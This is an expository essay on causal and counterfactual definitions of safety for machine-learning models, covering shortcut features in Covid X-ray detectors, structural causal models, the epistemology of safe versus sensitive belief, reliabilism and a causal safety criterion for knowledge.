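# Causal and Counterfactual Definitions of Safety for Machine-Learning Models

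## Causal models, counterfactual inputs and shortcut features

Causal and counterfactual definitions of safety state conditions under which a machine-learning model would still have been right if circumstances had been somewhat different. The idea comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, where a belief that is true by luck does not count as knowledge. Causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about causes from data, provides the mathematics for reasoning about what would have happened in different circumstances. Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same questions because models with excellent test scores kept failing in new settings. A test score is the share of correct outputs on a set of examples. It cannot show whether a model detects a disease or something that happened to accompany the disease in those examples.

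Covid-19 detectors are a well-documented case of models using shortcut features. Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained neural networks to recognise the disease on chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a detector the same way. The images of Covid patients came from a GitHub collection compiled from scientific publications and other online sources, and the images of patients without Covid came from a single American hospital. The shoulders tend to sit at the upper border of the picture in the Covid images and slightly lower in the hospital's images, and the markers for left and right differ in style. The detector used these differences, and it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs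 of disease, such as the cloudy patches in the lungs (opacities) that radiologists look for, accounted for only a minority of the detector's performance.

The problem was widespread, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names it as a major reason why a systematic review found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic. The problem also depends on who assembles the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset from computer scientists, but none in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

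### The detector as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each. In the standard formulation, which *cc-Shapley* (2026) sets out compactly, every variable is a function of its direct causes and of an error term, which stands for whatever else affects it. Three variables are enough for the Covid detector. Y is the disease (1 if the patient has Covid), Z is the source of the image (1 for the online collection, 0 for the hospital) and X is the image itself:

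- Y = U₁
- Z = U₂
- X = f(Y, Z, U₃)

No variable in the model causes Y or Z, so their error terms alone determine them. The image depends on both Y and Z. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the patients have Covid, and that an opacity appears in four out of five of them and in no healthy patient. Suppose also that the shoulders sit high in images from the online collection and low in images from the hospital, except in one image in twenty, where the positions are reversed. For each patient, U₃ then encodes whether an infection would show in the lungs and whether the shoulders are in the unusual position for that source. The compilers of the training data took every positive from one source and every negative from the other, so Y and Z always match in that data, although neither causes the other.

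In the training data, everyone whose image came from the online collection has Covid, so observing Z = 1 raises the probability of Y = 1 to 1. An intervention instead sets Z from outside, replacing the equation Z = U₂ with Z = 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. Framing every X-ray in the style of the online collection does not change who has Covid, so the probability of Covid stays at one half. Intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. Someone who sets the flame by pouring in kerosene and lighting it changes how well the meat cooks but does not change the position of the gas knob.

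A counterfactual is about one particular case. Take a Covid patient from the online collection whose image shows an opacity and high shoulders. What would the image have looked like had it come from the hospital? The first step is to work out the patient's error terms from the known facts: the infection does show in the lungs, and the shoulders are in the usual place for that source. The next is to set Z to 0, and the last is to solve the equations again with the same error terms. The opacity stays and the shoulders drop. In general the counterfactual input, the image as it would have been had Z been z, is

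X(z) = f(Y, z, U₃).

Structural counterfactuals do not involve reasoning backwards from a supposition to its possible causes. So even though every hospital image in the training data shows a patient without Covid, the model does not imply that this patient would have been healthy if the image had come from the hospital. For the same reason, nobody can find X(0) by picking another image from the hospital's archive, since that would change the patient as well as the source. Someone usually has to construct the counterfactual input, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they moved the shoulders in an X-ray to the top corners of the picture.

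We can use the invented numbers to compare some simple detectors on two populations. The first is cases like those in the training data. The second is patients at a new hospital that frames every X-ray as the online collection does, which amounts to an intervention setting Z to 1.

| The detector answers "Covid" if it finds | Accuracy on cases like the training data | Accuracy at the new hospital |
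|---|---|---|
| high shoulders | 95% | 50% |
| an opacity | 90% | 90% |
| either sign | 97% | 52% |

Training that rewards accuracy alone favours the detector that accepts either sign, and the harm appears only at the new hospital. The detector learns to use the shoulders because they are the cleaner signal in the training data, where one image in twenty breaks the pattern, while one Covid patient in five has no opacity. One reason models learn shortcuts, according to Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, is that the features relevant to the task can be noisier than the irrelevant ones.

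### What counts as a shortcut feature

The target feature is the property that a model's designers want it to detect, which is lung disease in this example. A shortcut feature is correlated with the label in the training data but has no causal link to it that is relevant to the task, so the correlation may not hold in new data. Published definitions differ, and Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) complain in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still has no unified one.

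Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut feature as one that helps a model on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network learned to use location, and it did no better than guessing once the shapes swapped places. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would all have solved the original task. They write that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) states a similar idea as a statistical condition, in which during training the spurious feature carries information about the label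 that the core feature lacks, and in deployment it carries none. Shoulder height meets this condition because, on X-rays without an opacity, high shoulders predict Covid in the training data but not at the new hospital.

Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, define shortcut features using causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. An open path in such a graph is one that transmits association between two variables, such as a chain of causes or a path through a common cause. A feature is a shortcut if at least one open path between it and the prediction target is not the same in training and deployment. Their example is a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. Covid affects which hospital admits the patient, and the hospital stamps the image, so the watermark is an *effect* of the disease.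 It is still a shortcut because hospitals elsewhere use a different watermark or none. They acknowledge that the definition is informal, since they give no measure of when a path counts as the same.

The watermark is a problem for definitions that require a shortcut to have no causal connection to the label. Li and colleagues summarise Bellamy's definition as one about non-causal correlation, which does not fit the paper's own central example. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a causal shortcut as a background feature "correlated with, but causally disconnected from, the feature of interest", which would also fail to count the watermark as a shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) distinguishes three ways a shortcut can come to accompany a label: the label generates the feature, the two share a common cause, or the association comes from how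 examples were selected for the dataset. Only in the first case is the shortcut an effect of the label. The clause "that the task is about" is meant to cover this case, because radiologists want to find disease by its effects on the lungs, not through a hospital's admissions policy.

A harder disagreement concerns associations that persist in new settings. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patient positioning between Covid and non-Covid images also existed in their second collection of X-rays, from other hospitals. By the definitions of Geirhos and Bellamy, a feature that still predicts the disease where doctors use the model is not a shortcut with respect to those places. Steinmann and colleagues would still call the correlation spurious, because their definition depends on whether the feature is relevant to the task as its designers intend it. Their example is the water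 behind a waterbird. Waterbirds do live near water, so the association is real and lasting, but a model that should recognise birds by their bodies should not rely on it. They add that a shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation, whereas Bellamy's shortcut features are properties of the data, regardless of what the model does.

Relevance to the task is the better criterion for whether a model uses the right features. A definition based on failure under changed conditions would find no fault with a detector that relies on patient positioning, as long as positioning kept predicting the diagnosis. The drawback of using relevance is that somebody has to decide which features are relevant, and this can't be determined from the data. Bellamy and colleagues accept much the same drawback when they argue that only causal knowledge can distinguish a shortcut from any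 other predictive feature. Li and colleagues try to avoid it with a comparative definition. They look at pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and agree in another, and ask which feature more often leads the model to separate inputs that share a label. But their core feature must match the label perfectly, which an opacity missing from a fifth of Covid patients does not. They also prove that where a core feature exists, every model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to it, so their definition treats ordinary errors as shortcuts.

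### Low risk of harm, or not easily wrong

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) takes the term "safety" from engineering and defines it as the reduction of both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its severity passes some threshold, so a wrong diagnosis is a safety matter and a badly compressed video is not. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty applies when they are unknown, for instance because the training data and the patients come from different distributions. Ordinary training addresses only risk at best. To reduce uncertainty, Varshney borrows the engineering principle of inherently safe design, which removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as in building an airship without hydrogen. For machine learning, this means choosing models that people can interpret and excluding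 features "not causally-related to the outcome", even if the model becomes less accurate on data similar to the training data. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) adds that explaining an opaque model afterwards is no substitute for using an interpretable one, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions.

The features the proposal keeps can be effects of the label as well as causes. If "causally related" meant "a cause of the outcome", a Covid detector would have to discard the opacities in an X-ray, which are an effect of the infection, and would have little left to use. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) sorted the features in 16 prediction tasks, drawn from tables of personal data, by their causal relation to the target. For diabetes, they counted education and former smoking among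 the causes, and high blood pressure and high cholesterol among the effects. In every task, models that used all features were more accurate than models that used only causes, in both familiar and new domains, and adding effects to the causes improved accuracy in new domains.

The result counts against a rule that keeps causes and discards effects, but, as Nastl and Hardt stress, it does not refute the theory behind causal prediction. A model built on the causes has the lowest worst-case error when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large, provided the dataset contains all direct causes of the target. Real datasets seldom meet that condition, and real shifts can be much smaller. The finding also does not justify relying on shortcuts, because it concerns average accuracy across populations, and a model can do well on average while using a feature that would make its prediction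 wrong for a particular person.

In epistemology, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. Vandenburgh puts this in terms of possible worlds, where a belief is safe if it is true in all nearby worlds in which one holds the same belief. Someone who reads 8:14 off a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief but not a safe one, since a minute later the clock would have led them to the same belief and it would have been false. Similarly, a model's prediction is safe if it is correct and remains correct in all relevant alternatives where the model gives the same output. This differs from safety in the engineering sense, which concerns harm. A model that sorts holiday photographs can make unsafe predictions without putting anyone at risk. A hospital that has a radiologist check every X-ray lowers the risk of harm from a bad detector, but the detector's outputs could still be wrong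 just as easily.

### Properties that are easy to confuse

A model's reliability is the share of its outputs that are correct over a given population of cases, so a claim about reliability has to name the population. The detector that accepts either sign is 97 or 52 per cent reliable, depending on where the patients come from.

Counterfactual invariance means that setting a given feature to a different value never changes the output. Here, the detector's output must be the same for X(0) and X(1) for every patient. The opacity detector is invariant to the image source. Output reliance means that changing the feature alone changes the output for some inputs. The detector that accepts either sign relies on the source, because a patient without an opacity is normally classified as "Covid" with one framing and "no Covid" with the other.

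Safety is a property of a single prediction, and changing the shortcut feature may not show whether that prediction is safe. In the earlier example of the Covid patient with an opacity and high shoulders, the detector that accepts either sign answers "Covid". It would have done so whatever the source, because the opacity would still have been there. But if this patient had been healthy and the picture framed in the same way, the shoulders alone would have produced the same answer, falsely. If that alternative is relevant, the prediction is unsafe. Whether a prediction is safe also depends on which causal model one accepts. In Bellamy's graph, the disease influences the choice of hospital, so a healthy patient might have gone elsewhere and had an X-ray without the watermark.

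Representation independence requires that an intermediate representation, the set of numbers a network computes on the way to its output, be statistically independent of the shortcut feature or, in some settings, independent of it given the label. A network might encode shoulder height in an early layer and not use it later, in which case its output would be invariant to the source although its representation would not be independent of it. Conditioning on the label also changes the result. In the Covid training data, disease and source always go together, so even a representation of nothing but opacities depends statistically on the source. Given the label, the source does not vary, so every representation meets the requirement, including one that consists of shoulder height alone.

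## Safety as the absence of nearby errors

Around 2000, the philosophers Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard each proposed that knowledge requires safety, meaning safety from error rather than from harm. They were responding to a problem that Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963: even a well-supported belief can be true only by luck.

### Safety and sensitivity

Robert Nozick had already suggested the sensitivity condition as a remedy in 1981. Under this condition, a person who believes P by some method knows P only if they would not have believed it by that method had P been false. To apply it, we find the world most like the actual one among the possible worlds where P is false, and check what the person believes there. A person who reads the right time off a stopped clock fails the condition, because a minute later they would have read the same time and been wrong.

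Safety requires P to be true in the nearby worlds where the person believes it by the same method. Sosa's version is a conditional: if the person were to believe P, P would be true. This is not equivalent to sensitivity, which says that if P were false, the person would not believe it. In ordinary logic "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A", but this does not hold for counterfactual conditionals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives an example from David Lewis, in which Olga would still have gone to the party if Boris had gone. It does not follow that Boris would have stayed at home if Olga had not gone. Perhaps he stayed at home but would have gone if she had not been there.

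Suppose a detector cannot distinguish Covid from SARS, a related disease, and correctly diagnoses a Covid patient in a hospital that also treats many SARS patients. If the nearest alternative to Covid is good health, the diagnosis is sensitive, because the detector would have output "no Covid" for healthy lungs. But the diagnosis is not safe, because SARS is also a nearby alternative, and the detector would have wrongly output "Covid" if the patient had had SARS.

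A belief can also be safe without being sensitive. In a hospital with well-protected records, the belief that nobody has faked a patient's X-ray is safe because forgery is a remote possibility, but it is not sensitive because a perfect forgery would fool everyone. Oddly, a doctor can therefore meet the sensitivity condition for "this patient has Covid" but not for "this is not a healthy patient with a faked X-ray", although the first claim entails the second. Nozick accepted the same result for the claim that one is not a brain in a vat, and so had to deny that we always know what we can see follows from things we know. According to the encyclopedia, avoiding this result is a strong point in favour of safety.

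Sensitivity also does not apply to mathematics, since no possible world makes a true theorem false. Safety needs an amendment here, so Pritchard requires that the method not easily lead to a false belief about something else. A broken calculator that shows 7 for every sum gives a correct answer to 3 + 4, and that answer could not have been false, but the method is unsafe because it could easily give a wrong answer to the next sum.

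Williamson and Sosa allow no false belief in any close world. Pritchard allows a few in the outer range of nearby worlds but none in the closest ones, because luck comes in degrees. We are luckier when a sniper's bullet misses by a centimetre than when it misses by a metre. Williamson also denies that safety gives us a procedure for identifying knowledge. Whether a case is similar enough to matter depends partly on whether we would credit the person with knowledge, so we cannot measure similarity first and then use it to decide whether the person knows. This is a problem for certifying a model, which would require measuring similarity first.

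### Why a reliable model can make unsafe predictions

Vandenburgh applies safety to machine learning through the user's beliefs. A user who trusts a model treats its output as sufficient grounds for belief, so the user holds the same belief in exactly those worlds where the model gives the same output. Nearby worlds where it gives a different output do not count against a prediction's safety. A detector that misses half of all Covid cases can still make safe positive diagnoses, as long as it would not easily have diagnosed Covid in someone without the disease.

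A belief can be unsafe even when the method that produced it is highly reliable. If one clock in a thousand has stopped, a person who reads them all will get the time right in at least 99.9 per cent of cases. But the belief they form from the stopped clock is unsafe, even if they happen to look when it shows the correct time, because they would have been wrong had they looked a few minutes earlier.

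Vandenburgh notes that the clock reader has a good method and an unlucky environment, whereas a model that uses shortcuts has a method that itself depends on luck. The Blue Bus case, a thought experiment from legal philosophy, is a closer comparison to such a model. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80 per cent of the buses in the city. Blaming the company would be right four times out of five, but the statistic has no connection with this particular crash. Medical models can be reliable in the same way. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a model that never reports it is 98 per cent reliable, but its negative result gives patients no information about their own case.

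A safety test changes the target feature and leaves the background alone. If a model correctly identifies a gull over water, we can replace the gull with a warbler, a land bird, and keep the water. If the model still answers "gull", its original answer was correct but unsafe. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test by combining healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and their detector performed worse on these images.

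Pritchard (2026) makes the same distinction in his own work on AI, *Generative AI is untrustworthy*. He describes a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. The parachute is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it. The same point applies to beliefs about a lottery ticket. We cannot know that a ticket has lost from the odds alone, however long they are, because the balls could easily have fallen differently. But we can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, because such a newspaper takes great care not to misprint it.

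Pritchard argues that generative AI is like the parachute, generally reliable yet unsafe, because it produces fluent falsehoods and invented sources in unexpected places. This is a reason to be wary of the technology as a source, but it does not establish that every answer is unsafe. A system that sometimes invents court cases may be in no danger of getting the capital of France wrong. Whether a particular answer could easily have been false depends on how the errors are distributed, so it cannot be determined from the overall error rate. Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge from generative AI if they check its output instead of simply trusting it.

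### The reliabilist reply

Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory of reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted it to computer simulations, whose calculations are too long for any person to follow. They argue that researchers can still be justified in believing the results if they have evidence from outside the calculation that the process is reliable. They name four sources of such evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

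On this approach, a model's use of the wrong features matters only to the extent that it makes the model unreliable in practice, an argument Vandenburgh attributes to Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*. A Covid detector that used shoulder height would then be acceptable wherever shoulder height kept predicting Covid. The approach has a practical advantage, since a hospital can measure how often a detector is right but has no tool for measuring how easily it could have been wrong. Methods for interpreting models do not provide that measurement, because it is often unclear how the features they highlight contribute to the output.

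But reliabilists require more than a good test score to call a model reliable. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network from 2016 that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy dropped to 48 per cent, so the original result was not mere memorisation. Durán still denies that the network's output would justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because the network has no connection with what researchers know about crime. He argues that evidence of reliability must include how well a model fits with established science. Reliability can also vary by place. IBM's Watson for Oncology succeeded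 in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' best diagnoses in South Korea and Denmark.

These additions bring reliabilism much closer to safety. If a model needs support from scientific knowledge as well as accuracy, its features matter in their own right, and Mishra's position is too simple. Grote, Genin and Sullivan's *Reliability in Machine Learning* describes another version of reliabilism, Buijsman's, which requires a process to be reliable only in a local range of circumstances. The range is set by a measure of similarity and must be wide enough to rule out an accidental match between input and output. But this means reliabilists also have to say which cases are similar. The paper also argues, against Durán's programme, that successful use and expert trust are good evidence where a field has settled standards for using a tool, but that machine learning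 tends to unsettle those standards when it enters medicine or criminal justice. The programme may therefore presuppose the understanding of these models that it was meant to provide.

Defenders of safety and reliabilists still disagree about errors that a model could easily make but seldom does. Vandenburgh mainly argues that we need knowledge before we stop inquiring and act. On this view, just as no court should punish the Blue Bus company based on its market share, nobody should act on a model's output without knowing that it is true. The analogy is weaker in medicine than in law, because doctors start treatment based on tests with known error rates and are often right to do so. The better argument for safety is that a shortcut's past accuracy depends on a correlation that can stop holding without warning, so a good record gives less assurance than it seems to. A reliabilist like Durán,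 who understands reliability as a tendency and not just as a track record, can accept much of this argument.

### Which worlds are nearby

Defining safety as the absence of nearby errors requires saying which worlds are nearby. The usual definition assumes a distance d(w, w′) between any two worlds and counts w′ as near w when d(w, w′) is below some limit ε. Vandenburgh gives two reasons why using the distance between a machine-learning model's inputs does not work, even though those inputs are already numbers. For images, which are grids of pixel values, this distance would be the average difference between corresponding pixels.

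The first is that nearby worlds can produce images that are far apart in pixel distance. If the patient had stood a few centimetres to the side, almost nothing about the world would have been different, but the ribs, lungs and shoulders would have fallen on different pixels. Removing an opacity 100 pixels across from an image 1,000 pixels across changes only about 1 per cent of the pixels. An image of a Covid patient can therefore be closer to an image of a healthy patient than to one of the same patient standing slightly to the left.

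The second is that distant worlds can produce the same image. Suppose the patient does not have Covid, but someone has broken into the hospital's records and replaced the X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's. The distance between the two images is zero, although much would have had to go differently for this to happen. No measure defined on images alone can distinguish the two situations, because the break-in leaves no trace in the image.

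Vandenburgh does not offer a replacement measure, but suggests that probability can do part of the work. We can treat the patient as a random draw from the people who come to the hospital. The nearby worlds then include any possibility whose probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. The detector that mistakes SARS for Covid shows how this works. Suppose that it answers "Covid" for every patient with either disease and for nobody else, and that 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have Covid. If s patients have SARS, the probability that a patient diagnosed with Covid really has SARS is

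P(SARS | output "Covid") = s / (s + 200).

With an illustrative threshold of 5 per cent, and treating everything below it as distant, the results are as follows.

| SARS patients | Chance that a "Covid" diagnosis is really SARS | Accuracy over all patients | Correct Covid diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 99.9% | safe |
| 10 | 4.8% | 99.0% | safe |
| 11 | 5.2% | 98.9% | unsafe |
| 50 | 20% | 95% | unsafe |
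| 200 | 50% | 80% | unsafe |

The eleventh SARS patient lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point and makes all 200 correct Covid diagnoses unsafe, even though the model and the Covid patients have not changed. The "no Covid" answers stay safe throughout because this detector never misses a case of Covid.

The sharp line between ten and eleven patients comes from the threshold, which somebody has to choose. The result also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If the detector wrongly diagnosed Covid in eight patients with each of three other lung diseases, each disease would account for 3.6 per cent of the "Covid" diagnoses and count as distant. Grouped together as "some other lung disease", they would account for 10.7 per cent and count as nearby.

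Improbable errors are a bigger difficulty. The chance that a lottery ticket wins is far below any sensible threshold, yet Pritchard regards a win as a nearby possibility. Vandenburgh's wording allows this, since the nearby worlds include the probable ones and may include others. The gull example also requires counting an improbable case as nearby. If warblers hardly ever fly over water, a rule based only on frequency makes the swapped picture a distant possibility, and a model that relies only on the water counts as safe. Vandenburgh counts that model as unsafe even if the correlation holds in the real world. One reason he gives for treating bird and background as independent is that we can intervene on each separately, which is a different standard of nearness from frequency. Frequencies alone would make safety little more than reliability among cases with the same output, so a model using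 a shortcut that kept working would count as safe. To identify it as unsafe, we need causal knowledge of which features can vary independently of one another.

### Right reasons in the wrong place

The SARS detector may be looking at opacities in the lungs, which are a real effect of both Covid and SARS, rather than using a shortcut. A philosophical example from Goldman (1976) has the same structure. A man drives through an area full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and correctly believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is good and he is judging by the right features, but on the standard view he does not know that it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a façade.

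The driver's possible mistake is about another building, since the barn in front of him was never going to be a façade. Calling his belief unsafe therefore requires the broader form of safety that Pritchard introduced for mathematics, in which the method must not easily produce a false belief about something else. Likewise, a ward full of SARS patients makes a Covid diagnosis unsafe even if the patient being diagnosed was never at risk of SARS. Vandenburgh sometimes describes safety as getting the right answer for the right reason, but the barn case shows that a belief can be right for the right reason and still be unsafe. An unsafe prediction is therefore not in itself evidence that a model uses the wrong features.

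Vandenburgh expects generative AI to create real versions of the barn case. Once enough of the photographs on a social network are fake, nobody can know that a genuine one is genuine just by looking at it.

### Possible attacks and likely attacks

In an adversarial attack, someone makes a small change to a model's input to change its output. Researchers have changed a classifier's answer by altering a single pixel. A model is adversarially robust if no such change can fool it, and many researchers regard this as a basic requirement. Vandenburgh argues that safety does not require robustness, because people would fail the same test. A trickster could paint mules to look like zebras, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know they are looking at zebras. The trick is possible, but it belongs to a distant world unless someone in the area is doing it.

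Safety therefore depends on how likely an attack is where the model is used. A hospital can make its X-ray detector safe by controlling who has access to the images, without making the detector harder to fool. A social network trying to identify automated accounts cannot control its model's input in this way, because the people who run those accounts write it, so the model itself may need to be robust. Some models describe one image correctly and fail on another that looks identical to a person, which Pritchard also cites as evidence that they do not see as we do. By Vandenburgh's standard, these failures affect the safety of a prediction only if the model could easily encounter such images.

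The same rule applies to other differences between training and use. A model has to cope with the distribution shifts that its users can expect, such as a new patient population or different hospital procedures, but not with every imaginable shift. These expectations can become outdated, because people change their behaviour when they learn how an algorithm makes decisions, and an attack becomes more attractive as more depends on the output. A prediction that was safe when a hospital installed the model may therefore be unsafe a year later, even if the model hasn't changed.

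### What the doctor can rule out

On Vandenburgh's account, a prediction's safety depends on the world, not on what the user can tell. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, propose a stricter condition, Safety\*, which takes account of the user's perspective. In their example, a doctor relies on an opaque AI system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The system works, its prediction is correct, and the doctor has evidence that the system is reliable. But AI systems sometimes malfunction, the doctor has no way to check this prediction, and a great deal depends on it. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that, relative to the doctor's perspective, the doctor's belief about the risk could easily be false. If Safety\* is necessary for knowledge, the doctor does not know the patient's risk.

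Durán and Formanek would reject this argument because they hold that good evidence of reliability justifies belief even when nobody can follow the process. The argument might also imply that doctors cannot gain knowledge from ordinary blood tests. Most doctors cannot inspect the machine that analyses a blood sample or verify its result at the bedside, and such machines break down too. If doctors do know what a blood test shows, defenders of Safety\* have to explain why an opaque AI system is different. They could answer that technicians understand how the blood analyser works and can recognise when it has gone wrong, whereas nobody may be able to do this for a neural network.

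The remedy would then be to give doctors a way to check the model's judgements. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that transparent models let doctors assess the reasons for a judgement, as they would with a colleague, and revise their own beliefs accordingly. Pritchard similarly holds that learning from generative AI requires support from outside the system. A second opinion from a pathologist would provide that support even if the model stayed opaque.

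## Safety as an intact causal link between fact and output

Deciding which worlds are nearby requires causal knowledge. Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, drops nearness altogether and uses a causal model to supply the relevant alternatives. Safety still means safety from error, but it now depends on whether the link between the fact and the evidence for it could have failed.

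### The thermometer and the party

Some beliefs are safe by the nearby-worlds definition but are not knowledge. Pritchard imagines a broken thermometer and a hidden helper who makes the temperature match whatever the thermometer shows. A person who reads 20 degrees has a true belief that could not easily have been false, because the helper would have matched the temperature to any other reading. But the person does not learn the temperature, because the thermometer is broken. Avram Hiller and Ram Neta get the same result without a helper by supposing that the thermometer measures a volatile substance that would have exploded at any other temperature.

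Pritchard (2012), in *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology*, accepts that no version of safety can exclude such cases. His example is a man who predicts the weather by tossing a coin, while a friendly demon changes the weather to match his predictions. His beliefs are true in every nearby world, but only because the facts depend on them. Pritchard therefore keeps safety as one requirement for knowledge and adds another, that the person's success must be due in significant part to their own abilities.

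The same problem can arise in medicine when the fact is stable. Suppose a child has a hereditary disease, and a detector reports the disease because it recognises the logo of a specialist clinic. The child could not easily have been born without the disease, so "this child has the disease" is true in all nearby worlds, whatever the detector uses as evidence. The detector fails the broader form of safety, which also covers the method's other results, if the clinic sees healthy children too.

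But the broader form also misses some cases. In *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, Zhao describes Roger, who asks his friend Novak whether the British intelligence service MI6 keeps human brains in vats and feeds them artificial experiences. Novak wrongly believes that it does and lies to conceal it, so he tells Roger, correctly, that it does not, and Roger believes him. Novak is reliable on every other subject, and the technology does not exist in any nearby world, so Roger could not easily have got a false answer to this question or any other. Yet his belief is true only because Novak's lie and mistake cancelled out. Defenders of safety can reply that Roger could easily have acquired a false belief about what Novak thinks. Zhao argues that if they count such beliefs, they will have to deny knowledge to people who clearly have it.

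Juan Comesaña's Halloween party case is meant to show that there can be knowledge without safety. Andy has hired Judy to stand at a crossroads and direct guests down the left road to his house. He doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. One guest seriously considers coming disguised as Michael, decides against it at the last moment, and gets directions from Judy. Comesaña holds that this guest knows where the party is, even though the same directions could easily have been false.

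Pritchard denies that the guest knows. He thinks people confuse this case, in which the guest is lucky that the belief is true, with one in which somebody is lucky to get the evidence, for example by happening to overhear a conversation. Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, instead argues that the belief is safe, because the danger had passed by the time the guest formed it. *Safety*, a chapter of the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, agrees, because once the guest has decided against the disguise, there is no close world in which the guest wears it. If the guest had decided by tossing a coin, the belief would have been unsafe, and we would also be less willing to call it knowledge.

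This defence works only if we hold the guest's earlier decision fixed, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason not to hold the past fixed in general. A woman who sees red shoes under red lamps does not know they are red if the owner could easily have put out white ones, even though the owner chose before she arrived. Bogardus's own counterexample avoids the dispute about timing because the danger is still present while someone reads the time. An accurate atomic clock stands near an isotope that could decay at any moment and set the clock to 8:22.

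### Errors in a causal model

Vandenburgh's causal models contain three kinds of variables. Exogenous variables have no causes within the model. Endogenous variables get their values from the model's equations. Error variables represent ways a causal link can fail. In the earlier model of the Covid detector, an error term alone determined whether a patient had Covid. Vandenburgh would make the disease an exogenous variable and use error variables only for failures in the links between variables. This matters because his definition lets us ignore an unlikely error but never an unlikely value of an exogenous variable.

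Once we assign values to all the exogenous and error variables, the equations determine everything else, so each assignment plays the role of a possible world. Suppose someone believes p on the basis of evidence E, and w is the actual assignment. Another assignment w′ is a relevant alternative if the value u that it gives to each error variable Uᵢ meets at least one of two conditions:

- Pr(Uᵢ = u | E) > π, meaning that this value is likely given the evidence
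- Uᵢ = u in w, meaning that the variable actually has this value

The belief is causally safe if p is true in every relevant alternative where E is true. The actual world always counts as relevant, so a causally safe belief is always true. The threshold π is the probability below which we may ignore an error. Vandenburgh does not give it a value and leaves open whether it varies with context. He prefers to treat the probabilities as objective, roughly how often the error occurs among cases with the same evidence, so the believer's estimate does not matter.

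His main example is a person who looks at a field and seems to see a sheep. S is 1 if there is a sheep in the field, and A is 1 if there appears to be one. The link from S to A can fail in two ways. An inhibitor, U′, is 1 if something would keep a sheep from being seen, such as a hedge. A trigger, U, is 1 if something other than a sheep produces the appearance, such as a pale rock. The equation is

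A = (S and not U′) or U.

S, U and U′ can take eight combinations of values, and there appears to be a sheep in five of them.

| S | U | U′ | What is in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | a visible sheep |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | a visible sheep and a rock that looks like one |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | a hidden sheep and a rock that looks like one |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | only a rock that looks like a sheep |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | only the rock, where a hedge would have hidden any sheep |

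Vandenburgh assumes that both errors are improbable given the appearance of a sheep. If the person is looking at an ordinary visible sheep, neither error has occurred, so U and U′ are 0 in every relevant alternative. S may still be 0 or 1, but with no sheep and no rock, nothing would look like a sheep. The actual situation is therefore the only relevant alternative that fits the evidence, so the belief is causally safe.

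If the person is looking at a rock while a real sheep stands hidden elsewhere in the field, the belief is true by luck. The trigger has occurred, so alternatives with U = 1 are relevant. One of them has a rock and no sheep, so the belief is unsafe. The nearby-worlds definition gives the same result only if the sheep could easily have been somewhere else. If the surrounding land is uninhabitable for sheep, there may be no nearby world without a sheep in the field, and the definition wrongly classifies the belief as safe.

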